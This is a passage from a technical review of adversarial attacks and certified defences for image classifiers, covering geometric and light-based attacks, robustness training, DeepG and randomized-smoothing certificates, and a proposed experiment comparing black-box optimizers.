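| Pixel attacks on randomly rotated pictures | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Random rotations, then gradually harder versions of both | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

Pixel training alone barely changed accuracy under random rotation, from 34.0% to 33.1%. Adding rotations to pixel training raised accuracy under rotation by 21 points but lowered it by 12 points under the pixel attack and by 25 points on unchanged pictures.

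Some of that drop came from the training method. The gradual schedule in the last row did better than the direct combination in all three columns. When Kamath and colleagues trained on one change and then the other, the classifier lost its robustness to the first. For example, accuracy under the pixel attack was back at zero after pixel training followed by rotation training.

Making a classifier resistant to rotation alone need not reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Yang and colleagues proved that there is no trade-off between robustness and accuracy for certain families of transformations, and found that training against the worst transformations improved ordinary accuracy on photographs of house numbers. Rowe and colleagues' best rotation-trained classifier was 95.5% accurate on unchanged CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 93.7% for the standard one. A rotation attack may therefore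 succeed because of a gap in the training rather than because accurate classifiers are unavoidably vulnerable.

### Attacks that the defender didn't expect

Pixel training does help against some other changes. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers with changes not used in their training. The six attacks were artificial fog, snow, stripe-like noise, elastic warping, changes within the JPEG image format, and pixel changes with a limited total size. All but the last are structured in some way, but most have far more than 20 parameters.

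Their score compares a classifier's accuracy with that of one trained against the attack in question:

A classifier's robustness to an attack can be scored as 100 times the sum of its accuracies at six sizes of change, divided by the sum of the best accuracies that training against the attack achieved at those sizes.

A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as if its designers had known the attack in advance. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the average score over the six attacks was 14.0 with standard training. Pixel training with an ℓ∞ limit of 4 levels raised it to 42.3, so robustness did transfer.

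Stronger pixel training reduced the benefit. At a limit of 32 levels, the average score fell to 31.8, although the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. Accuracy on unchanged pictures also fell, from 83.9% to 70.8%, which may account for part of the drop in the average score. Testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would have suggested that the classifier was becoming more robust.

Training with an ℓ2 limit instead raised the average to 50.7, and training against both kinds of limit raised it only to 50.9. The ℓ2 training helped substantially against every attack except fog. Transfer therefore seems to depend on how the change affects the picture. Pixel training helps with several changes that alter pixel values, but hardly at all with rotations and shifts, which move pixels.

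Kang and colleagues also found that random versions of their four new attacks had little effect on a classifier, while optimized versions caused confident errors. The optimized snow was lighter than the random snow. The attacks were targeted, which makes random versions less likely to succeed. Still, a classifier can withstand nearly all simulated snowfalls and fail on a carefully chosen one.

### Would a person still give the same label?

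An error counts against a classifier only if the original label still fits the changed picture. Kang and colleagues include this in their definition of an attack, which must not change the true label "according to an oracle or human". But they allowed changes up to the point where pictures began to confuse people, so the scores include some borderline cases.

Rotations of up to 30 degrees rarely raise this problem, because people easily recognize a tilted horse, though larger rotations can. Kamath and colleagues measured how often a classifier's label stayed the same under rotations of up to 180 degrees, including on handwritten digits. But a 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a classifier that changes its label may be right. A shift can also push part of an object out of the frame.

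The triangle of light can't completely hide an object in the digital tests. Zhao and colleagues fixed its opacity at 50%, so each pixel beneath it becomes an even mixture of the photograph and the light's colour, and outlines remain visible at half their original contrast. The triangle fits inside a circle whose radius is at most 0.2 times the picture's shorter side, so in a square picture it covers at most 5.2% of the area. When they raised the limit to 0.3, the attack succeeded more often, but they rejected this setting because the light began to resemble a broad obstruction.

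The triangle might change the appropriate answer without hiding anything. One CLIP model stopped attending to a bed and returned "kite", and a captioning model described a swan as a kite. A bright, translucent triangle looks a little like a kite, and "kite" is one of the 80 labels. Another CLIP model shifted its attention from a banana to the wheel of a cart and returned "bicycle". COCO photographs often contain several objects, so a light that makes a different one stand out could change a person's answer too. However, the models were 93% to 98% accurate without the light, which suggests one label was usually the clear choice.

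To settle this, someone would have to show people the attacked pictures and have them choose from the same 80 labels. Zhao and colleagues report no such test. Rowe and colleagues say people can't distinguish their rotated pictures from versions with added pixel changes, but don't report a test with people either.

Even a rough human baseline would help. If people mislabel a share h of the attacked pictures and the classifier mislabels a share a, then at least a − h of the pictures fool the classifier but not people. Meta-CLIP mislabeled 77% of the pictures under the triangle attack. If people mislabeled 20% of them, at least 57% would still show a weakness in the model.

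### Large changes and rare changes

If the original label still fits, the classifier has made an error however large the change is. But the size of the change matters to the claim that its structure caused the error. The largest triangle, in white over a mid-grey part of a 224 by 224 picture, has an ℓ2 norm of about 5,600. The earlier estimate for an ImageNet classifier was that an attacker with nine random directions would need a norm of about 6,700 to fool it on most pictures. These norms are close, and CLIP models may differ from that classifier, so the triangle's size could contribute as much to its success as its shape does. A test with unstructured noise of the same norm and the same number of queries would help to separate the effects of size and shape.

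Deliberate attacks only require the harmful setting to be possible, so it matters little for them whether such changes are rare in practice. When Zhao and colleagues projected triangles onto real objects and filmed them, the models misclassified some of the frames.

The objection is stronger for accidental errors. The Natural Light Attack searches for harmful spots of light that could plausibly occur naturally, yet it lowered the CLIP models' scores by at most 3 points. Random spots of the same kind should do even less harm. The spotlight result suggests the opposite for robots, since random lights ruined most attempts, but nobody has measured how often a real workspace has lighting like that.

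## Does a small parameter space help the defender too?

A classifier's developers can search any parameter space that an attacker can. They can test the same rotations before release, train on the ones that cause errors, and sometimes prove that no permitted setting causes an error. Such a proof is harder than an attack because it has to cover every setting, while an attack needs only one that causes an error.

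### What a grid can prove

A grid search that finds no error doesn't prove that none exists, because errors may lie between the grid points. The inequality used to show that an error is surrounded by other errors can rule these out, because it also shows that a correct answer is surrounded by correct ones. M(θ), the lead of the likeliest wrong label over the correct one, changes by at most L per unit of distance. (Each parameter runs from 0 to 1, and distance is the largest change in any one parameter.) So if the correct label leads by m at a tested setting, no setting within m/L of it causes an error.

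The defender can cut the parameter space into cubes of side h and test the centre of each one. Every setting is within h/2 of the centre of its cube, so if M is −Lh/2 or lower at every centre, the classifier is correct over the whole space. Researchers call such a proof a certificate.

Suppose k = 3 and L = 2, and the correct label leads by at least 0.1 at every tested setting. The cubes can then have side 2 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.1, which makes ten per axis and 1,000 in all. In general, a lead of m requires (L/2m)ᵏ cubes. The table keeps m at 0.1 and gives the cost for one picture:

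| Parameters (k) | Queries if L = 2 | Queries if L = 20 | Time if L = 20, at 1,000 queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 116 days |
| 9 | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 32 million years |

An attack also takes more computation as k grows, but it can take much less than a proof by grid. Finding a box-shaped failing region 0.3 wide takes about 152,000 random draws at k = 9. With around nine parameters, an attack may therefore be feasible when a proof by grid is not.

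The defender can save queries by using cubes of different sizes. With L = 2, a query where the correct label leads by 0.8 shows that no attack succeeds within a cube of side 0.8 around it, so the defender needs small cubes only where the lead is small. The worst case is still exponential in k. Wang and colleagues proved that their search, which repeatedly divides the most promising boxes, needs up to about (L/ε)ᵏ rounds to come within ε of the worst setting.

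The defender also has to know L, but Wang and colleagues note that computing the smallest valid L for a neural network is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every network. An upper bound on L is enough for a proof, but one that is ten times too high multiplies the number of cubes by 1,000 when k = 3.

Wang and colleagues instead estimate L from the steepest slope between the settings they have queried. This is weaker than a proof, because they may have missed a steeper slope. In their four-parameter test of rotation, shift and size, one ImageNet classifier labelled 54.0% of the pictures correctly at the worst setting found, but only 31.1% passed the estimated bound. That left about 23% of the pictures undecided, because the search found no error on them but the bound could not rule one out.

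When the parameters take only whole values, the defender can try every setting and doesn't need L. Shifts of up to 3 whole pixels in each direction give 49 pictures. But the one-pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 picture has about 17 billion settings if each colour channel has 256 levels, so even a discrete space with five parameters can be too large to search completely.

### Training on the worst settings

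Training doesn't require a proof, and Engstrom and colleagues simply used the worst of ten random draws. In 2019, Yang and colleagues added a penalty to this kind of training. Since a small rotation shouldn't change the label, they reasoned, it shouldn't change the predicted probabilities much either. Their training minimizes

loss(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x)),

where f gives the network's predictions, x is the original picture, x′ is its most damaging version among ten random draws, and y is the correct label. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

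They tested the networks on the same 775-point grid as Engstrom and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 and on the house numbers of SVHN:

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, no attack | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Worst of 10 draws | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
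| Worst of 10 draws, with penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |

The penalty removed 22% of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by about one point. It also made training with less compute more effective. Training with the penalty and a single random draw per picture gave 73.5% accuracy under the grid, higher than training on the worst of ten draws without the penalty. A network whose architecture has some rotations built in reached 71.6% after training on random rotations.

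When Yang and colleagues repeated some of the tests with 7,500 grid points, accuracy fell only slightly further. Errors that the coarser grid misses are therefore probably uncommon, though this isn't guaranteed. Networks can also reach high accuracy without the penalty. A rotation-trained network by Tramèr and Boneh, also from 2019, kept 82.5% in a similar test.

Researchers are still developing such penalties. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes one that encourages a model to rely on the same parts of a picture before and after a geometric change. In one of its examples, the model trained without the penalty labels a rotated milk can as a cocktail shaker, while the model trained with it labels the can correctly.

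### Certificates from pixel bounds

A network's L is hard to find, but the effect of a rotation on a picture follows a known formula. Balunović, Baader and colleagues use this formula in DeepG, a program described in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019). DeepG applies the covering argument to the picture, and a separate verifier handles the network.

DeepG first splits the range of angles into short intervals. Within each interval, it calculates each pixel's value at sampled angles and fits one straight line below those values and another above them. The pixel's true value may cross a line between two samples, so DeepG uses the value's maximum rate of change to bound how far it can cross, then moves the line outward by that amount.

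In one DeepG example, a pixel in a handwritten digit changes as the digit rotates from 0 to 45 degrees. The first candidate for a lower bound on the pixel's value is the line 1.07 − 0.9φ, with φ in radians. DeepG calculates that the value can fall below this line by 0.08, adds a tolerance of 0.02, and lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.9φ. The verifier then carries the bounds for all pixels through the network, layer by layer. If the resulting bounds guarantee that the correct label has the highest score, the network classifies the digit correctly at every angle in the interval. If the check fails, either the network misclassifies the digit at some angle or the bounds were too loose.

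With one parameter, DeepG and random sampling together settled almost every case. A CIFAR-10 network labelled 74 of 100 pictures correctly. DeepG certified 65 of them for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and 100 random rotations per picture fooled the network on 8, leaving one undecided. A second network was tested with four parameters: rotation by up to 1 degree and tiny changes in size, contrast and brightness. Of 79 correctly labelled pictures, DeepG certified 43 and random draws fooled the network on 3, leaving 33 undecided even though the ranges were much smaller.

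How a network is trained affects how many pictures DeepG can certify. On handwritten digits shifted by up to 2 pixels, training against pixel attacks alone gave little protection. Random shifts still fooled the network on 45.5% of pictures, compared with 52% after standard training. But adding pixel attacks to training on random shifts raised the share DeepG could certify from 46.5% to 77%. DeepG's bounds include some pictures that aren't exact shifts of the original, and a network that tolerates pixel changes is more likely to label those correctly.

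Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) build certification into training in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*. At each step, they pick a random setting of the transformation, take a small interval around it, and calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel can have in that interval. They pass these ranges through the network and train it on the worst scores that could result, as well as on an ordinary transformed picture.

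Constant ranges are quick to calculate but looser than DeepG's sloping lines, so they need very short intervals. To certify rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, the method used 100,000 intervals of 0.0002 degrees for a single parameter.

They also trained a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera picture. With ordinary training, the certified average error under rotations of up to 2 degrees was 97.6 degrees, which is useless. Certified training reduced it to 8.1 degrees and lowered the error on unrotated pictures from 6.1 to 5.4 degrees.

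Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, made DeepG faster by replacing its step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once. A CIFAR-10 picture took 7.6 seconds instead of 2,390. That comparison overstates the speedup, because they ran the old version on an ordinary processor, and Yang, Laurel and colleagues had timed it at 78 seconds with other settings and hardware. The new version is still fast enough to make short intervals practical. On handwritten digits, using intervals of 1 degree instead of 6 raised the number of certified pictures from 86 to 98 out of 100.

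### Certificates from random copies

Randomized smoothing needs neither the grid nor the network's L. The defender makes many copies of a picture with random settings, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change by the attacker only shifts the centre of the random settings, so most of the copies could also have been drawn from the unaltered picture. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to changes such as blur, brightness and rotation.

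For a brightness shift b, with normally distributed random shifts of standard deviation σ, the returned label can't change as long as

|b| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the share of random copies that get the winning label and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.4, certifying shifts of up to 0.4 requires p to be above 84%. The defender estimates p from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Li and colleagues set at 0.1%.

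The number of copies this method needs does not have to grow exponentially with k. Li and colleagues used 100,000 copies for brightness alone and the same number for a five-parameter combination of blur, shift, brightness and contrast. However, more parameters make the condition stricter. If k settings combine by simple addition and each may move by up to σ, the corner of the permitted box is σ√k from its centre. The winning label must then account for 84% of the copies at k = 1 and 99.9% at k = 9. This is demanding, but far more practical than making 10¹⁸ queries.

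The shortcut works only if applying the change twice has the same effect as applying it once with different settings. Two brightness shifts, for example, add up to a single shift. A second triangle of light, however, adds another triangle to the picture instead of moving the first. Two rotations of 15 degrees also don't exactly match one of 30, because each rotation blurs the image slightly.

For rotation, Li and colleagues therefore went back to a covering argument. They rotated each CIFAR-10 picture to 556 angles, used random pixel noise to certify each result against small pixel changes, and proved that every angle in between gives a picture within the certified distance of a tested one. With nine such parameters, this method would again need too many test pictures to be practical.

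### How much researchers have certified

The table gives the share of all test pictures that each method certified as correctly classified under every rotation in the range:

| Pictures and range | Balunović and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Yang, Laurel and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30° either way | 86% | 97% (for 50°) | 94% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, 10° | 65% | 71% | 63% | 65% |
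| CIFAR-10, 30° | 11% | 64% | – | – |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5° | – | – | 17% | 18% |
| ImageNet, 30° | – | 30% | – | – |

(Tiny ImageNet is a smaller, low-resolution version of ImageNet. Li and colleagues supplied the 11% figure for DeepG.)

Small differences in the table mean little, because the networks differ and some results rest on only 100 pictures. The two figures of 65% for CIFAR-10 come from the same network, and random rotations fool it on 8 of the 74 pictures it labels correctly. No method could therefore certify more than 66, so further progress on CIFAR-10 needs a better network.

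On ImageNet, smoothing against rotation lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures from 74.4% for an ordinary classifier to 46.2%. Under the strongest rotation attacks that Li and colleagues tried, the smoothed classifier was right on 37.8% of pictures and the ordinary one on 37.0%. The defender gained a guarantee for 30.4% of pictures but hardly any accuracy under attack. The benefit was much clearer for brightness and contrast changes of up to 40%, where the method certified 61.4% of pictures and attacks reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero.

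### Where the guarantee ends

All of these certificates cover a formula for changing a digital picture, and the result can differ from what a camera records. Cohen and colleagues, for example, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. When an aircraft banks, new parts of the scene enter the corners of the picture, but the formula fills those corners with black. The camera may also add blur and noise.

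Li and colleagues allowed for some mismatch between the formula and the physical event by certifying robustness to rotation and brightness changes combined with a further pixel change of ℓ2 norm up to 0.05. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is about a quarter of one brightness level per colour value. Rounding to whole levels typically causes a slightly larger error, so the allowance is far too small to cover the mismatch.

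An attacker can also combine changes. Separate certificates for rotation and brightness don't cover a picture that is both rotated and brightened, so the defender needs a joint certificate, which is harder to obtain. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 63.6% of pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees, 61.4% when they added brightness changes of up to 20%, and 55.2% when they also added the small pixel change. Combining changes also adds parameters. Rotation, shift and the triangle of light together have 12, and a grid with ten values for each would take a trillion queries.

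Some changes have no convenient formula. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives weather and facial features as examples. One response is to define the change with a generative network, where adjusting the settings makes a face older or a sky cloudier. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) certifies classifiers over such settings. Its pixel bounds for rotated and shifted digits were about 40% tighter than DeepG's.

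*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) concentrates the random copies on realistic variations of a picture. On celebrity faces, this method kept a certified accuracy of 86% at a noise level where ordinary smoothing had collapsed to answering "no smile" and scored 45%. These certificates depend on how well the learned model represents the real variation, so a certificate over the settings of a generative network that has never produced fog doesn't cover fog.

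The defender's most basic difficulty is having to choose the family of changes before the attacker does. A classifier with a perfect certificate for rotation may still fail under a patch of coloured light, and an attacker can switch to that instead. Robustness sometimes extends to changes outside the certificate. Li and colleagues tested their five-parameter classifier on a benchmark of roughly 20 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and frost, at the highest severity. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures was 67.4%, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary classifier, but the benchmark also includes blur, brightness and contrast, which the training had covered. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 18.3% to 21.9%, and AugMix, a training method that offers no certificate, reached 25.7%.

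## What experiment would test the claim?

In existing attacks, the number of parameters tends to vary with the size and direction of the perturbations. An experimenter can use artificial attacks to vary each one separately, then check the results on more realistic attacks.

### Attacks that differ in k

Start with 64 fixed patterns of the same size as the picture, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. An attack with k parameters combines the first k patterns, v₁ to vₖ, into a change whose ℓ2 norm is always ε:

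g(x, θ) = x + ε · (c₁v₁ + … + cₖvₖ) / ‖c‖, where cᵢ = Φ⁻¹(θᵢ).

Each setting θᵢ runs from 0 to 1. Applying the inverse normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, to uniformly random settings makes all directions equally likely. A setting of 0.5 switches its pattern off, so the attack with eight patterns can make every change that the attack with four can. The values k = 4, 8 and 16 count as few parameters, while 32 and 64 go beyond that range.

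The experiment would compare three sets of patterns that differ in how closely they align with the classifier's gradient: broad waves, random noise, and the leading gradient directions of a different network.

The experiment also needs a version with redundant parameters. For example, an attack could use eight patterns but have 32 parameters, with a fixed rotation of the coefficients spreading the 24 directions that have no effect across all 32. The errors, the fraction of parameter choices that cause them and the size of the changes would stay the same, so random draws would succeed as often as before. If guided optimizers do worse as more redundant parameters are added, the number of parameters itself matters.

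Spots of light would provide a more realistic test. One spot has two position parameters, and each extra spot adds two more and a relative brightness, so one to seven spots give k = 2, 5, 8 and so on up to 20. The experimenter can scale the combined change to norm ε. Rotations can only serve as a separate check, because halving the pixel changes from a rotation produces a blend of the original and rotated images, not a smaller rotation.

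### Why fixing the size is not enough

Suppose the classifier's boundary is flat. A guided search can then query the original picture, query each pattern alone and compute the best combination, which takes k + 2 queries including the final one. The number of random draws depends on how the size of the change compares with the smallest change within the family that causes an error. The table gives the draws needed for a 95% chance of success:

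| Patterns (k) | Guided search | Random draws, twice the smallest size | Random draws, four times the smallest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 34 | 11 |
| 16 | 18 | 145 | 17 |
| 32 | 34 | about 1,970 | 36 |

At twice the smallest size, random search falls far behind guided search as k grows. At four times the smallest size, it keeps up even at k = 32.

Now suppose the experimenter fixes ε and goes from 8 random patterns to 32. The extra patterns halve the smallest change that causes an error, so the same ε is now four times that minimum instead of twice. Random search needs 36 draws instead of 34, while guided search needs 34 queries instead of 10. The gap nearly disappears, even though k has quadrupled. An experimenter who only fixed ε could therefore wrongly conclude that the number of parameters doesn't matter.

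Under the rule of Godfrey and colleagues, the success of ℓ2 changes in random subspaces depends on ε√k, so the experimenter should also compare attacks with the same ε√k. If the experiment uses three values of ε, each half the one before, this comparison needs no extra runs, because ε√k is the same for k = 4 at the largest size, k = 16 at the middle size and k = 64 at the smallest. The experimenter can use a pilot study to choose the sizes so that errors exist for some pictures but not all.

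### Optimizers and tuning

Seven black-box optimizers would cover the main types: independent random draws, stepwise random search, a genetic algorithm, differential evolution, particle swarm, CMA-ES and TuRBO. Gradient ascent with restarts could run alongside them, with its gradient calculations counted separately because they are not queries.

Each optimizer should be tuned over the same number of configurations, say 50 for each k and size, on 200 pictures that are not in the test. All of them should use the same loss and be able to restart. Nugent and Deng gave CMA-ES and TuRBO restarts but ran differential evolution as a single population of 500 for 2,000 generations. This may be one reason differential evolution found milder failures in their standard networks.

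A fair comparison also gives each attack access to the same information. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) re-examined a published comparison in which a new attack could use four substitute networks and Square Attack had none. The new attack needed 1,242 queries on average, and Square Attack needed 2,317. When Suya and colleagues started Square Attack from examples that already fooled the substitutes, its average dropped to 117.

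Each search should run for up to 10,000 queries, with the query count recorded at its first success. These counts give the success rate at every smaller budget, so only optimizers whose steps depend on the total budget need separate runs for each budget.

The pattern attacks require 90 combinations of five values of k, three pattern sets, three sizes and two definitions of success. With 1,000 pictures, seven optimizers and five random seeds, they would take at most 31.5 billion queries per network, or a year of computing at 1,000 queries per second. Stopping each search at its first success would shorten this. A first version with one pattern set, two values of k and two sizes would take at most 32 days.

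### Measuring what there is to find

Testing 10,000 uniformly random settings on each picture gives an estimate of the failing fraction, the share of all settings that cause an error. If the true value is 1%, the estimate will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of it. If none of the tested settings causes an error, the failing fraction is probably below 0.03%. The same tests show how well random search performs for any number of tries up to 10,000.

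The attainable success rate is harder to measure. At k = 4, fixing the norm leaves only three dimensions to search, so a million evenly spread points give about 100 per dimension. For larger k, the experimenter can pool every error that any optimizer finds in any run and add million-query searches on a sample of the pictures. This gives a lower bound on the rate, since every search may miss some errors.

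Because the search spaces are nested, every perturbation available at k = 4 is also available at k = 16. If an optimizer fools the network on a picture at k = 4 but fails on the same picture at k = 16 with the same ε, the failure must be due to the search.

### What each explanation predicts

The outcome to compare is the gap between the best and worst optimizers' success rates. The four explanations for small gaps make different predictions:

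| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Few parameters | With ε√k constant, the gap grows with k. Idle settings alone also widen it. |
| Large changes | The gap shrinks as ε grows, at k = 64 as well as at k = 4. |
| Good alignment | At equal k and ε, the gap is smaller for broad waves or gradient directions than for random noise. |
| An easy definition of success | The gap is small when any wrong label counts, and appears for a chosen label or a small budget. |

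More than one of these can be true, and size and alignment can partly substitute for each other. To test whether k has an effect beyond that of the failing fraction, the experimenter can compare pictures with similar failing fractions at different values of k.

The gap also vanishes when changes are too small for any optimizer to succeed. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested pixel attacks that use the model's probabilities, with several limits on how much each pixel could change. At a limit of 1 level out of 255, no attack succeeded more than 31% of the time. At 32 levels, all but one reached 100%, and the exception reached 79%. The experimenter should therefore compare optimizers in settings where random draws find about 20% to 80% of the attainable errors.

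A two-parameter example from Roith and colleagues illustrates the last prediction. When any wrong label counted as a success, consensus-based optimization stopped at once because its starting sample already contained a misclassification. When the attack had to produce one chosen label, it could succeed only in a very small region at the edge of the permitted range, and natural evolution strategies needed more steps than before.

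Zheng and colleagues chose targets from the middle of the network's ranking of labels. They raised the query limit from 10,000 to 100,000 because most attacks would otherwise have produced no targeted errors. An attack with four parameters may be unable to reach a label ranked that low, so the fifth most likely label is a better target for this experiment.

### Results that would refute each version

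The weak version of the claim is that almost any optimizer finds errors where they exist. Testing it requires defining "almost any" in advance. One reasonable rule is that at least six of the seven optimizers must find half of the attainable errors within 1,000 queries. The weak version would be false if two or more tuned optimizers missed this threshold in most families with k up to 20.

The strong version of the claim is that the choice of optimizer hardly matters. A gap reliably above 5 percentage points in most of these families, at budgets where random draws find some but not all of the errors, would refute it. To support it, the experiment would have to show that every pair of optimizers differs by less than 5 points. Finding no significant difference wouldn't be enough, because a small experiment could easily miss a real one.

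Even if the optimizers agreed at k = 4 and k = 16, the number of parameters might not be the reason. It would count against that explanation if they agreed equally at k = 64 with the same ε√k, or if idle settings made no difference.

### How many pictures

To compare success rates p₁ and p₂ on separate sets of pictures, the number of pictures needed in each set is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

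where p is the average of the two rates. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 60% from 70% takes 356 pictures per optimizer.

Testing both optimizers on the same pictures usually takes fewer pictures than testing them on separate sets, because only the pictures on which they disagree help measure the difference. If one optimizer alone succeeds on 15% of pictures and the other alone on 5%, 155 pictures are enough to detect the difference. Using the same pictures would not reduce the number needed if the optimizers' successes were unrelated.

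Seven optimizers form 21 pairs, and testing each pair at 5% would produce false alarms. Dividing the significance level by 21 raises the number of paired pictures needed in the same example to about 300. Showing that two optimizers are within 5 points of each other takes about 690 pictures if they disagree on 20% of pictures and are truly equal. A test set of 1,000 pictures is enough for all these cases. Zheng and colleagues drew five such sets from ImageNet, with one picture per class, and the attacks ranked in the same order on each set.

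The gap between the best and worst optimizers needs its own correction for chance. If seven optimizers each had a true success rate of 65% and succeeded independently, the best and worst would still differ by about 4 points on 1,000 pictures. Randomly shuffling the optimizers' names among their results for each picture, and repeating this many times, shows how large a gap chance alone produces.

The experiment should run every search with several seeds, because a lucky start can decide the result. Repeated runs on one picture don't count as separate pictures, so the analysis should average the runs for each picture first, then estimate the uncertainty from the variation between pictures.

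### Why averages over successes mislead

Many studies average the number of queries over successful attacks only, which makes an optimizer look faster when it fails on hard pictures. In one CIFAR-10 test by Zarzecki and Arabas, the INFO optimizer first succeeded after 1.0 steps on average and the genetic algorithm after 4.2, but INFO succeeded on only 53% of pictures, compared with 97% for the genetic algorithm. If every failure counts as the full 500 steps, the averages become 234 for INFO and 17 for the genetic algorithm.

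Plotting success rate against queries avoids having to choose a penalty for failure. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) similarly plots accuracy against the size of the change, sometimes with computing time added. It forms a best-attack curve from the lowest accuracy that any attack achieves at each budget, then scores each attack by the area between its own curve and that one. The same score would work with queries on the horizontal axis.

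The results for handwritten digits show why a single threshold is risky. Two attacks, DeepFool and FAB, cut accuracy sharply while barely changing the images. But neither brought accuracy below 1%, so a test that measured only how large a change was needed to reach that level would have counted both as failures.

### What existing studies lack

Sheatsley and colleagues come close to the right method. They split known attacks into a "surface", which determines the direction that looks most damaging at each point, and a "traveler", which moves through the space. They recombined the parts into 576 attacks, 568 of them new, which let them change one part while keeping the rest. They ran ten trials and tested 1,690 hypotheses about the parts with a strict significance threshold.

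But the attacks that Sheatsley and colleagues compared have full access to the network and count any wrong label as a success. They can also change any input value, so the number of parameters varies only between datasets, from about 40 features to 3,072. The attack rankings on CIFAR-10, which has the most features, didn't carry over to the other six datasets. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's dimension, but its images and network also differ.

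They also found that rankings can depend heavily on how a network was trained. In one test on handwritten digits, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one, so the proposed experiment needs at least one network of each kind.

BlackboxBench offers 29 query-based attacks in a common framework, but most pair an optimizer with a different way of changing the image, and some also use substitute networks. Zheng and colleagues took each attack's settings from its original paper where they could, so the attacks were not equally tuned. All the attacks add pixel noise within a norm limit.

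Zheng and colleagues varied the dimension by resizing pictures from 32 to 400 pixels on each side, and found that smaller pictures were harder to attack. But they kept the same limit on the change to each pixel value, so the largest possible ℓ2 change rose with the dimension and was 12.5 times greater for the largest pictures than for the smallest.

Suya and colleagues recommend testing attacks that aim for a chosen label, make only small changes and are run against adversarially trained networks, because nearly every attack succeeds in easier conditions. They also advise running attacks until the success rate levels off. This is the right way to estimate the attainable success rate, but differences between optimizers may have vanished by then, so success rates earlier in the run matter too. Most of their experiments concern pixel changes computed on a substitute network, and they don't vary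 the number of parameters.

Three studies from 2026 address parts of the problem. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* uses image collections built to isolate the effect of resolution. In one collection, going from 64 to 400 pixels per side reduced the average squared change per pixel needed to cause an error by a factor of 15. The number of pixels rose by a factor of 39, so the total squared change grew about 2.5 times. Whether the attack needed a smaller or larger change therefore depends on the norm. The study examines how large a change must be, so it doesn't settle how much the choice of optimizer matters.

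*GRAPE* (2026) compares several optimizers, including Bayesian methods, on attacks with 784 and 1,024 parameters. Random search needed about nine times as many queries as the best method in both cases. This fits the idea that optimizers differ more when there are many parameters, but testing it also requires the same comparison with 4 or 8 parameters.

Nugent and Deng come closest to testing the claim, but their tasks differ in scenes and objects as well as in the number of parameters, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. A simple extension would add idle settings to the 13-parameter chair scenes and repeat the searches with several seeds.
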